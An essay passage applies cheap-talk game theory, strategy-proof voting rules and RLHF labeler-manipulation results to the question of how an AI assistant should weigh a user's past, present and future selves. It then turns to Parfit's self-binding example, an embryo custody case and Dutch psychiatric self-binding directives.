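The classic model is Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message that costs nothing, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Sobel and Crawford did not have one person's selves in mind. To apply their model here, let the sender be the present self and the receiver the assistant. Let θ be the share of the bonus that the assistant would spend on travel if it knew exactly how strong the present wish was. The present self always wants the assistant to spend a little more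 than that, because it cares less about the absent selves than the assistant does. The size of this extra is the bias, b. If y is what the assistant actually spends, then

assistant's loss = (θ − y)²

present self's loss = (θ + b − y)²

Before hearing anything, the assistant considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Exact numbers cannot stay credible, because if the assistant believed them, a user with a θ of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. Vaguer messages can stay credible because a user can then exaggerate only by a large amount. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and users can say only "a little", which they use when θ is below 0.3, or "a lot". The assistant spends the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A user with a θ of exactly 0.3 would like to spend 0.4, midway between the two, so either message suits them equally. Users with weaker wishes do better with 0.15 and those with stronger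 wishes do better with 0.65, so no one gains by misreporting.

Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, that applying the same balance at every boundary makes each range 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width x, their widths add up to Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since x must be positive, N messages can survive only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With a bias of 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the limit is two. With a bias of 0.02, it is 0.8 for five messages and 1.2 for six, so the limit is five.

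| Bias | Range of θ that each message covers | Share of the bonus the assistant spends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.15, 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–1 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.26, 0.50, 0.82 |

If the bias is 0.25 or more, the assistant can learn nothing at all from what the user says. Even with a small bias, the two sides can get stuck in what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the assistant ignores every message and the user therefore has no reason to choose one with care. (Sobel and Crawford's original proof that these partitions exist contained mistakes, but Kono and Kandori (2021) confirmed the theorem and repaired the proof.)

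The model assumes that wishes can have any strength. If they come in only a few grades, honesty is easier to sustain. In one of Wolitzky's examples, θ can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A user with a bias of 0.1 would report honestly, because the smallest possible lie would overshoot what they want by 0.15, while the truth falls short by only 0.1. With the bias Wolitzky uses, 3/16 (about 0.19), that lie is closer than the truth, so the user no longer always reports honestly.

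### Who loses when nobody believes strong claims

People with an urgent need are the worst affected. If the assistant knew that a user had to fly to a dying parent, it would spend the entire bonus. But with a bias of 0.1, the strongest thing that user can credibly say is "a lot", and the assistant spends 0.65. Someone with a θ of 0.35 who would like a beach holiday also says "a lot" and gets 0.65, which is more than they wanted. The urgent user is telling the truth, but the assistant can't tell how urgent their need is because so many other people would say the same thing.

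Users can communicate modest wishes much more precisely than strong ones. With a bias of 0.02, the weakest message covers only 0.04 of the scale, while the strongest covers 0.36. Everyone knows that users tend to ask for more than they want, so a user who asks for very little is easy to believe.

People who exaggerate lose as well. With a bias of 0.1, the present self's average loss is about 0.041 when the assistant can distinguish only two messages. If the present self could guarantee its honesty, the assistant would spend exactly θ, and the present self's loss would be only 0.01. Without that guarantee, the present self would add a little to what it reports, and the assistant knows that.

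By its own standard, the assistant loses about 0.031 on average when it second-guesses the user. It could cut this loss to 0.01 or less by promising to spend whatever the user asked for, since the user would then ask for only 0.1 too much. Sobel and Crawford's receiver cannot make such a promise, because it decides what to do after hearing the message. Wolitzky notes that more becomes possible if the receiver can commit to a rule beforehand. Developers could build such a rule into an assistant, but an assistant that judges each claim afresh is in much the same position as Sobel and Crawford's receiver.

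In the bonus example, the bias grows with the amount the present self wants to spend, because the average falls further short of that amount. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, analyses this kind of case. A decision maker wants to choose the average of several people's ideals, and each person knows only their own, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. People whose ideal is above the middle exaggerate upwards, and people whose ideal is below it exaggerate downwards. With three people, his formulas imply that everyone whose ideal is above about 0.55 sends the same message.

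Kawamura applies his results to questionnaires that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For three people and five possible answers, his formulas assign 45% of the scale to "strongly agree", another 45% to "strongly disagree", and about 1% to "neutral". The decision maker can therefore learn almost nothing from the word "strongly" about how strong a person's view is.

Kawamura's method also applies to the bonus, assuming the present self knows the other two ballots are 0.2 and 0.3. The dividing line then falls to about 0.33, so a present self that wants to spend 0.6 sends the same message as one that wants to spend everything. The assistant takes the wish to be about 0.66 and spends 0.39. For the user who wanted 0.6, that is only 0.02 more than the assistant would have spent if it had received and believed an honest report. A user who wanted to spend everything also gets 0.39,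 but would have got 0.5 from an assistant that trusted them.

Yes-or-no questions are more likely to get honest answers. Kawamura shows that, with any number of people, answering one suitable yes-or-no question honestly is always an equilibrium, because a person who can only say yes or no cannot exaggerate. In the bonus example, the assistant could ask whether the user wants to spend more than 0.3. The present self would answer truthfully, and the assistant would spend about 0.38 after a yes and 0.22 after a no.

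### Counting which way people lean

Chatbot developers already collect many either-or answers of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labelers compare pairs of responses, and developers train a model to give the sort of response the labelers tend to choose. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that labelers who can vary the strength of their choices can always gain by misreporting, and that this gain disappears when only the direction of each choice counts.

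It may seem odd that a choice between two answers can have a strength. In the standard model of such choices, people are more consistent when they care more. If a labeler values one answer more than another by an amount d, the probability that they choose it is

σ(d) = eᵈ / (1 + eᵈ)

The chance of choosing one option over the other is 50% when d is 0, 73% when d is 1, 88% when d is 2 and over 99% when d is 5. Someone who mildly prefers short answers, with a d of 1, would choose the short one about 73% of the time if they were answering honestly. They overstate the preference by choosing the short answer more often than that.

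In the simplest case, the model makes only one kind of choice and learns to give short answers as often as the labels favour them. If this labeler supplies a third of the labels, acting as though d were 2 makes the model give short answers 5 percentage points more often, and acting as though d were 5 makes the increase nearly 9 points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that multiplying one's true preferences by a larger number always helps, so no exaggeration is optimal because a larger one would help slightly more.

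Suppose every labeler always chooses the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. Honest labelers are then already fully consistent, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer. They can lie only by choosing the answer they like less, which moves the model the wrong way. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the training then works like a separate vote on each question, with no reward for a false vote. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the trained model can give different answers with different probabilities and their proof allows only certain kinds of preferences.

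A labeler's utility for an answer has to be a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, such as length and tone, and the developers must train the model on the same mix of questions that it will get in use. The result about strength also assumes that honest choices follow the formula above and that each labeler supplies the same share of the labels on every question. Real labelers fall between the two cases, and the more decisive they are, the less they can gain by exaggerating. A labeler with a d of 5 already chooses their favourite more than 99% of the time, so exaggeration adds almost nothing.

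Wojtowicz and colleagues had different people in mind as labelers, but the labelers could also be one user's past and present selves, rating an assistant's suggestions over many years. Some of the assumptions then look doubtful. The user's questions change as they change jobs or have children, so the mix of questions in the old ratings will not match the mix the assistant gets now. The proof also requires that a labeler's weight not depend on what they report. If the present self rates fifty suggestions in an evening and the past self rated five a year, the present self gets most of the weight unless the assistant corrects for it, so the user could overstate a present wish even if every rating were honest.

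If only the direction of a preference counts, a desperate wish also carries no more weight than a faint one. When each labeler supplies the same share of the labels on every question, the trained model acts as if it picked a labeler at random each time and followed that person's choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible total welfare in the worst case, where a small minority has a very strong preference and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. People's preferences did not follow that pattern in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the loss was limited. A user who has to reach a dying parent, and whose other selves would all mildly prefer to save the money, closely fits the worst case.

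## Which rules make lying pointless, and what do they cost?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows a few rules that give several selves a say and never reward a false ballot. Each one excludes odd preferences, offers only two options or leaves part of the decision to chance. An assistant that uses one of them has to accept some bad choices.

### Taking the middle wish

In the bonus example, the past, present and future selves want to spend 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 on travel. An assistant that takes the median spends 0.3, even if the present self claims to want 1. The present self could lower the result by reporting less than 0.3, but it wants to spend more.

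Endriss gives the general argument for why lying doesn't help when the median report decides the outcome. With an odd number of voters, a voter whose ideal is above the median can't move it by reporting something even higher. Reporting something lower either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from their ideal. The same reasoning in reverse covers a voter whose ideal is below the median, and a voter at the median already has what they want.

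The argument works only if preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options lie along a line, each voter has one favourite point on it, and of two options on the same side of that point, the voter always prefers the nearer one. Preferences about many amounts fit this description, but some do not. Suppose the present self wants a trip that costs 0.6 of the bonus, and 0.3 would buy only an unwanted weekend nearby. It would then rather spend 0.2 than 0.3, and could get its way by reporting 0.2.

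*A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) proves a result about a voter choosing from a range, which also lets us view the median as a menu. The absent selves' ballots set the ends of the range, so the present self can bring about any amount from 0.2 to 0.3 and always gets the one nearest its ideal. If the absent selves agree exactly, the range is a single point and the present self has no influence.

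The median's drawback is that it ignores how far each wish is from the result. The present self gets 0.3 whether it wants 0.31 or the whole bonus. How much this matters depends on how we measure the loss. The median always minimises the total distance from the voters' ideals, as *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) notes. Here that total is 0.4, against about 0.47 for the mean. But the mean does better if large misses count for more than small ones. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two by the sum of squared distances, which can be up to twice as large for the median as for the mean. In the bonus example, the sums are 0.100 for the median and 0.087 for the mean. With three selves, the median's sum is at most 1.5 times the mean's, which happens when two selves agree exactly and the third wants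 something else.

### Adding fixed ballots

The median belongs to a family of strategy-proof rules. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered rules that use only each voter's ideal point, treat all voters alike and never pick an option if everyone prefers another. When preferences are single-peaked, every strategy-proof rule of this kind takes the median of the voters' ballots and a set of fixed ballots, with one fewer fixed ballot than there are voters. For three selves, the assistant's developer would therefore choose two fixed ballots in advance.

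| Fixed ballots | Share of the bonus spent | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.30 | The ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 0.20 | The lowest wish wins |
| 1 and 1 | 0.60 | The highest wish wins |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | The default of 0.25 stands unless all three selves are on the same side of it |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.33 | The result tends to be closer to the mean |

The present self has no reason to lie under any of these rules. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) shows that even spacing, as in the last row's pair, gives the highest expected welfare of any strategy-proof rule if losses are squared distances and each ideal is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale.

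These rules also resist groups of voters who lie together, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains. Past and present selves with similar wishes therefore cannot gain by exaggerating together, though they could when the assistant took the mean.

But the present self must not be able to place the fixed ballots or add extra ballots of its own. If the assistant treated the fixed ballots as a user setting, the present self could put both at 1 and get its 0.6. If the assistant counted each repetition of a request as a new ballot, the present self could get 0.6 by asking three times, because the median of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.6.

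This year's ballot also becomes part of next year's record. A present self that wants to spend 0.6 every year can safely report 0.6. But one that wants to spend a lot this year and save from then on could report 0.3. This year's result would still be 0.3, and next year's median would include a more frugal ballot. To prevent this, the assistant could ask separately about this year and later years.

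Choices that involve several amounts are harder. Taking a separate median for each amount gives no self a reason to lie, provided that each self's ideal for one amount doesn't depend on the other. The more obvious way to extend the median to two amounts, choosing the point with the smallest total distance from everyone's ideals, does reward lying. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) finds that, with two amounts and an even number of voters, separate medians give a total distance at most about 1.41 times the minimum.

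When there are three amounts to set, taking the median for each one separately can produce a result nobody wanted. Suppose the past self would spend the whole bonus on a piano, the present self on travel and the future self on a new roof. For each purchase, two of the three ballots are 0, so the median is 0 and the assistant buys nothing.

### Two options, and who picks them

A majority vote between two options never rewards a lie, but somebody has to pick the two options. In the holiday example, the past and future selves both rank the mountains first, then the seaside, the city and staying at home. The present self agrees except that it puts the seaside first. In a vote between the seaside and the mountains, the mountains win by two to one. But if the present self asks the assistant to choose between the seaside and the city, the seaside wins unanimously. Every ballot is honest, yet the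 present self gets its way by not mentioning the mountains. A menu of options protects against lying only if the person choosing from it cannot change it, and the present self decides what is on the menu when it frames the question.

One remedy, described in Gibbard's (1977) *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, is to collect everyone's rankings, draw two options at random and use the rankings to hold a majority vote between them. A false ranking can only turn a vote against the option the voter prefers. But the four holidays make six possible pairs, and the mountains win in three of them, the seaside in two and the city in one. So the assistant has a one-in-six chance of booking the city, although all three selves would rather go to the mountains or the seaside.

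The present self can also improve its odds by adding options to the list. Suppose it suggests a second beach resort, which all three selves rank just below the first. There are now ten pairs, and a beach resort wins five of them, so the chance of a beach holiday rises from a third to a half. To prevent this, the assistant would have to draw up the list itself, or at least treat similar options as one.

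### Drawing a moment at random

Gibbard's simplest scheme is to put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and choose whatever it ranks first. A ballot affects the outcome only if it is drawn, and then it alone decides, so voters should always put their true favourite first. The assistant would apply this to one person by drawing one of their selves at random and doing what that self wants.

Letting a rule use chance adds few other ways to make lying pointless. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, considered any procedure with finitely many players, options and moves. He calls a procedure straightforward if every player, whatever their utilities, has a move that is best no matter what the others do. He proved that every straightforward procedure is a lottery over unilateral procedures, where only one player can influence the outcome, and duple procedures,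 where the outcome is always one of two fixed options. The 1977 paper had proved this for ranked ballots, and the later theorem also covers reports of utilities if only finitely many reports are possible.

If there are at least three options and the procedure must also never choose one that everybody ranks below another, only the lottery over dictators remains. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms*, proved that any rule which respects unanimity and does not leave "too much" to chance is either dictatorial or open to manipulation, so a designer cannot avoid this limit by using chance sparingly, for example only to break ties.

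Random dictatorship, which draws one self by lottery and gives it its favourite, misses good compromises. Suppose the past self wants to spend Sunday practising the piano and the present self wants to watch football. Each assigns a utility of 1 to its own favourite, 0 to the other's, and 0.8 to lunch with friends. Drawing a self at random gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Both would prefer lunch, but the assistant never chooses it because it is neither self's favourite. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) lists this as one of the two main faults of random dictatorship, alongside the large variance of its results.

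A lottery can do better if the assistant knows more about the selves' preferences. For a single amount, one rule that Huang and colleagues analyse has the assistant toss a coin. On heads, it takes the mean of the three wishes, and on tails it follows one self drawn at random. Suppose the present self reports 0.9 instead of 0.6. On heads, this brings the result 0.1 closer to what it wants, an average gain of 0.05. But one time in six, the coin lands tails and the assistant draws the present self. It then spends 0.9, which misses that self's true ideal by 0.3, an average loss of 0.05. The gain and loss cancel out, so the present self gains nothing on average by lying.

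Measured by squared distances, this rule is on average at most 1.5 times as bad as the mean, while the limit for the median is 2. Lying is pointless under this rule only if each self cares just about the average size of the miss. If a self minds large misses more than proportionally, it can gain from a small exaggeration, which brings a distant mean closer and does very little harm if the assistant draws the false ballot. Huang and colleagues prove that if each self's loss is the square of the miss, no lottery can improve on the factor of 2.

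### Why a lottery suits small choices

Suppose an assistant orders 300 dinners in a year and draws one of three selves at random to decide each one. Each self will decide about 100 dinners, usually within about eight of that, so the variance that makes a single draw risky mostly averages out. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that drawing afresh for every question gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one person and following them throughout. But drawing one self in January could mean a year of dinners that only that self likes.

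A person usually decides only once whether to sell a house or adopt a child, so gains and losses can't average out over repeated decisions. One self gets its favourite option, and the others may have to live with their worst option for decades.

Repeated draws are even worse when the choice is irreversible. Suppose the person wants to sell the house in only 1% of their moments, perhaps after a burst pipe. If the assistant draws a moment every week and sells as soon as it draws one of these, drawing any other moment only delays the sale, and there is a 65% chance that the house is sold within two years.

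The assistant also has to stick to the result of each draw. Otherwise, a present self with a one-in-three chance of winning could cancel the booking whenever it lost and ask for another draw. With three attempts, its chance of winning at least once would be about 70%. But refusing to draw again means refusing a user's direct request, which some people would find hard to accept when the only reason is that they lost a random draw.

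### Following one fixed moment

An assistant could instead always follow one of the person's selves, such as the self of the first of January. That self is a dictator, so nobody gains by lying about their own wishes. The other selves can still have some say. In the serial dictatorship that Gibbard describes, a second voter chooses among the options that the dictator likes equally well. If January's self doesn't care which restaurant the assistant books, the present self can choose.

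The drawback is that the chosen self may know too little. If the person loses their job in March, an assistant still following January's wishes will keep planning an expensive summer holiday. Letting the person pick a new moment after bad news would fix this, but it would also let them pick whichever moment's wishes match their current ones.

### The general price

When preferences can take any form, the loss from making lying pointless can be very large. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labelers who compare a model's responses and want to steer it towards their own tastes. They first show that labelers can gain by lying under existing training methods.

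In their example, two labelers judge answers by two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. The first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. One answer scores 1/2 on both features, and the other scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, the first answer wins with a total of 1 against 3/4. But if the first labeler claims to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the first answer's total falls to 1/2 while the second's stays at 3/4, so the second answer wins. In the worst case, a single labeler who lies this way can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

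A strategy-proof method prevents such lies, but it can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any strategy-proof method can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best attainable welfare, measured by the labelers' average utility.

The proof treats training as an election. Suppose each labeler gives their favourite answer a utility of 1, their second choice almost 1 and everything else almost 0. A training method that never rewards lying would also be a voting rule with that property, so if it doesn't use chance, it must either follow one labeler or restrict itself to two answers. If it follows one labeler, that labeler's favourite might be everyone else's last choice, while their second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then picks an answer worth about 1 in total when it could have picked one worth almost k, the number of labelers.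 If it restricts itself to two answers, all the labelers might want something else, and they get almost nothing.

Choosing at random does not help, for the same reason that the lottery missed Sunday lunch. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite, which they value at 1, but all share a second choice that they value at 0.99. Following a randomly drawn labeler gives an answer worth about 1 in total, while the shared second choice is worth 9.9. Under Gibbard's 1978 theorem, a strategy-proof method could also sometimes choose between two answers fixed in advance, but if there are enough possible answers, those pairs will rarely include the one that everybody likes.

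### A median for training models

Kleine Buening and colleagues then look for assumptions under which a method can do better. They suppose that each labeler's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can adjust each feature independently. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons, with a margin of error. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the observed choices most probable.) The algorithm then takes the median weight for each feature across labelers. The margins of error allow a range of possible medians, so it scores each way the model could behave using the least favourable medians in that range, and selects the behaviour with the highest score.

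If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, the model would turn each feature all the way up when its median weight was positive and all the way down when it was negative. A majority vote would in effect decide between those two options for each feature, so a labeler who claimed a weight of 100 instead of 1 would change nothing.

In practice, estimation errors can flip a sign, so honesty is only approximately the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a labeler can gain at most about √(d/n) by lying, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes. Four times as many comparisons would halve this limit. The limit is higher for a labeler whose comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model might behave.

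With honest labelers, average welfare falls short of the best attainable by at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

again leaving out constants and how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and the second comes from estimation error. With many labelers, and many more comparisons from each, the shortfall approaches zero.

This guarantee depends on the median weight settling close to the mean as the number of labelers grows, which requires the weights to be spread fairly evenly around the mean. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the other 40% give it a weight of 1, the median stays at −0.1 and the mean at 0.34, however many labelers there are. The model would then turn the feature all the way down, although turning it up would be better for the group as a whole.

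### When the labelers are moments of one life

Kleine Buening and colleagues had separate people in mind. If the k labelers are instead k moments of one person's life, k no longer has a clear value. Dividing a life into three periods gives a worst case of a third of the best attainable welfare, and dividing it into fifty years gives 2%, though the person's wishes are the same either way. Most of a person's wishes usually stay the same from one year to the next, so an actual life is probably far from the worst case.

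The same similarity weakens the algorithm's guarantee, which assumes that the labelers' weights are independent draws from one distribution. A thousand evenings from the same year provide closer to one independent draw than to a thousand. The algorithm also needs n comparisons from every moment. Past selves rated only what they came across, and future selves have not rated anything, so the assistant would have to predict the missing answers.

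Dividing the record more finely doesn't solve this. If a user has rated 10,000 pairs of suggestions and we leave d out of the formula, dividing the record into ten moments of 1,000 ratings each makes both terms about 0.32. Dividing it into a hundred moments of 100 ratings each lowers the first term to 0.1 but raises the second to 10.

The 1/k result assumes that every labeler might lie. The loss is much smaller if the absent selves' reports are already fixed and only the present self can misreport. Suppose all utilities run from 0 to 1, and the assistant ignores the present self and picks the option with the highest total utility for the others. The present self loses at most 1, so the average over k selves falls short of the best possible by at most 1/k. With ten selves, the shortfall is at most 0.1, compared with 0.9 in Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case.

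The assistant could still give the present self a say by letting it choose from a menu of every option whose total for the absent selves is within, say, 0.1 of their best. Suppose the user needs to fly to a dying parent, and two absent selves each have a mild preference of 0.04 for saving the money. Flying lowers their total by 0.08, so it is on the menu, and the user can choose it without having to convince the assistant that it is urgent.

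## What changes when the present self disowns later objections?

The rules in the previous section make it pointless for the present self to lie about its own wishes, but they don't stop it from lying about another self's wishes. They assume that each voter controls only one ballot. However, the future self's ballot is a forecast based partly on what the user says, so the present self may be able to change that ballot as well as its own.

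In the bonus example, the past, present and future ballots were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The median was 0.3, and the present self couldn't improve on it by misreporting its own ideal. But if the present self persuades the assistant that the future self will want to spend 0.9, the median rises to 0.6, which is what the present self wants. Any forecast of 0.6 or more would have the same effect, and a forecast of 0.45 would move the result to 0.45.

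The median also guarantees that no group of voters can lie in a way that benefits all its members. The present self can manipulate the median without violating this guarantee, because it casts the future self's ballot as well as its own and gains at the future self's expense. An honest forecast would have given the future self its ideal of 0.3.

The present self could also ask the assistant to ignore the future self. That leaves ballots of 0.2 and 0.6, and if the assistant picks the point halfway between them, it spends 0.4. The halfway point is a mean, so overstating works again, and the present self can get its 0.6 by claiming to want 1. The assistant could avoid this by replacing the missing ballot with one of Moulin's fixed ballots. If the developer had set that ballot at 0.3, the result would still be 0.3, and the present self would have gained nothing by excluding the future self.

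False forecasts are harder to exclude because users know a lot about their own futures. Someone about to have a child or move abroad can tell the assistant things that no record contains. An assistant that ignored everything users said about their later wishes would be safe from this kind of lie, but its forecasts would be much worse.

### "I won't mind" and "ignore me if I do"

Later events can prove one of the two kinds of disowning wrong, but not the other. For example, the traveller who changed the dates of their last three trips now says that the dates are final. If a fixed ticket costs £100, a flexible one costs £150, and replacing a fixed ticket would cost another £100, the fixed ticket is cheaper on average only if the chance of changing the dates is below 50%. The traveller's record suggests that the flexible ticket would be cheaper, but if the assistant believes the assurance, it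 buys the fixed one and the present self saves £50.

If the user asks for new dates a month later, the assurance was wrong, and the later self has to pay for a new ticket. This doesn't show that the user lied, since plans can change for reasons nobody foresaw. But the assistant can give the next such assurance less weight.

Some assurances are harder to refute because acting on them helps make them true. A person who tells an AI assistant they will be glad they bought a motorbike may become a keen rider because they own one, even if they made this up to get the assistant's approval.

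Later events can't refute an instruction to ignore complaints. If the later self complains, that is exactly the situation the instruction was written for.

But people usually give a reason for such an instruction, and others can sometimes check it. Somebody could verify "I'll be drunk" at the time, whereas "I'll have become selfish" is the present self's opinion of someone with different values.

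### The Russian who distrusted his older self

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will automatically give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man asking for her consent as only his later self. Years later, his ideals have faded, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

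It is hard to explain why the wife should refuse her husband's later request. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, and Parfit thinks most people believe this whatever the promise was about. An exception is when something impairs the judgment of the person who received the promise. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to hand over cigarettes, the friend can ignore later begging, because addiction is distorting what the smoker asks for. But Parfit stipulates that the wife doesn't see her husband's change of mind as a sign of poor judgment. He has thought about it, and he now wants to keep his land.

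The wife can still refuse if she believes that she made her promise to somebody else. Parfit explores a view of identity on which a person's survival consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. He compares a life to the history of a nation, which historians may divide into Medieval England and what followed without supposing that one country vanished overnight. If the connections between the young socialist and the middle-aged landowner are weak enough, the wife may see them as two successive selves. Only the young man could then release her from the promise, and he no longer exists, so she is like someone who promised a dying friend to look after their children.

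One objection is that the young man can't make his later self a different person just by saying so. Parfit notes that the wife cannot choose what she believes about her husband. If he has lost his socialism but kept his memories, his sense of humour and his love for her, she may reasonably think he is the same man with different politics. An assistant should be equally wary when a user says that anybody asking for fast food next month "isn't really me", because the user has given it an instruction but very little evidence about who will be asking.

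Another objection is that if the older man is someone else, the younger one may have had no right to give away his property. Parfit mentions a related argument about promises. If I promise that my later selves will help you, it is plausible to reply that I can bind only my present self, just as I can't make promises for my neighbour. This doesn't release the wife, since the promise was hers and she may have changed very little. But we can extend the argument to the document, because the young man signed away estates he had not yet inherited, and their eventual owner may be the later self. The more firmly the wife believes that her first husband is gone, the less authority he seems to have had over the land.

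Parfit's example also relies on sympathy for the peasants. Suppose instead that a young landowner fears becoming generous and makes his wife promise to block any future gift of his land. If he later becomes a socialist, she has just as much reason to refuse him, by Parfit's reasoning. Anyone who thinks she should break this promise but keep the one in Parfit's example relies on a view about who ought to have the land, and an assistant that reasoned this way would be judging its user's values.

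### Different selves, opposite verdicts

Some American courts have used the idea of separate selves to protect the later self. *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) discusses *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, a Massachusetts case from 2000 about a married couple who had stored frozen embryos at a fertility clinic. On the consent forms, the wife wrote that she should have the embryos if the couple separated. The husband signed every form, but he signed all except the first before she had filled them in. When they divorced, she wanted to use the embryos and he objected. The court found that the forms were not a binding agreement between the spouses. It added that it would not have enforced even a clear agreement, because enforcing it would have made him a parent against his will.

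Matsumura objects that the husband's earlier choice was also about becoming a parent, so the importance of the subject is no reason to protect his second choice over his first. Refusing to enforce such agreements also disappoints the other party and makes it harder for later couples to plan. These last two points have less force for most instructions to an assistant, since nobody else is counting on Alice to eat salad. Matsumura's main objection still applies, and it works against both sides. Parfit's wife and the court both distinguish a husband's earlier self from his later one, but she sides with the earlier self and the court sided with the later, so the distinction doesn't settle which self should prevail.

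*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) raises a similar difficulty about people who restrict their own later choices, such as a gambler who tells a poker website not to let them play beyond a certain point. Many philosophers think that removing an option reduces a person's autonomy, particularly if they would have chosen it. If each self has its own autonomy, the limit reduces the autonomy of the later self who is playing. But if autonomy belongs to the whole person, the gambler may still be autonomous, because they have chosen a course for their life that they will largely endorse.

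This test gives a less favourable result for the Russian. The gambler wants the limit before sitting down, objects to it at the table, and is glad of it the next morning. An assistant wouldn't need to exclude any of these three selves to keep the limit, because two of them favour it. The Russian, however, may hold his new views for the rest of his life, so the young man can get his way only by excluding decades of later selves who disagree with him. Disowning later objections therefore makes the most difference when a lasting majority of selves would object, which is also when it is hardest to defend.

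### How psychiatry handles the same request

Some people with severe mental illness ask their doctors to ignore their later objections by signing a self-binding directive, a document in which they consent to compulsory admission or treatment during a future crisis. It is also known as a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a study of views in Germany, it differs from an ordinary advance directive in that a representative of the treatment team also signs it, and the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

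*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) includes an interview with a psychologist who described one patient's directive. If the patient develops manic symptoms, or reduces or stops her medication, staff are to admit her at once and start a particular drug. Such directives suit illnesses like bipolar disorder, in which severe episodes come and go. During an episode, people often lose mental capacity, the ability to make a treatment decision based on their own fundamental values, and they regain it when they recover.

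The Netherlands is one of very few countries with specific laws on self-binding directives. It introduced them in 2008 and revised them in 2020. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), a patient must be at least 16 and have mental capacity, as assessed by an independent physician. The patient and the clinician responsible for their care then write down when compulsory care should begin, what it may include, how long it may last and when it must stop. The directive also needs an expiry date and the names of relatives or friends to contact. GGZ Oost Brabant, a Dutch mental health provider, tells its patients that the patient, the responsible clinician and the medical director must all sign.

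Even then, clinicians can't act on the directive in a crisis until a judge has authorised the treatment and a second, independent psychiatrist has reviewed the case, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025). To change or cancel the directive, the patient must repeat the steps they took to make it, including the capacity assessment. A patient in a manic episode would probably fail that assessment and so be unable to cancel the directive when it is needed.

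Scholten and colleagues report that authorisation for compulsory care can take more than four weeks, while a person can become severely ill within days. Van Melle and colleagues favour a special procedure in which a psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts make a joint request and a judge decides within 24 hours. A draft amendment on the Dutch government's consultation site, internetconsultatie.nl, would allow temporary compulsory care while the judge considers the request. In *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, Nauta and Meynen (2025) describe the wider law on compulsory care as valuable in its aims but so bureaucratic that it takes time away from patients.

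Other countries give patients less power to bind themselves. Under German law, a patient can refuse treatment in advance but cannot set their own conditions for compulsory treatment. England and Wales had no specific provisions for this when Scholten and colleagues compared the three systems in 2023. Researchers there have proposed that patients use an existing kind of advance directive to ask for an assessment when certain symptoms appear. Two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree to the admission.

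### What people with bipolar disorder think

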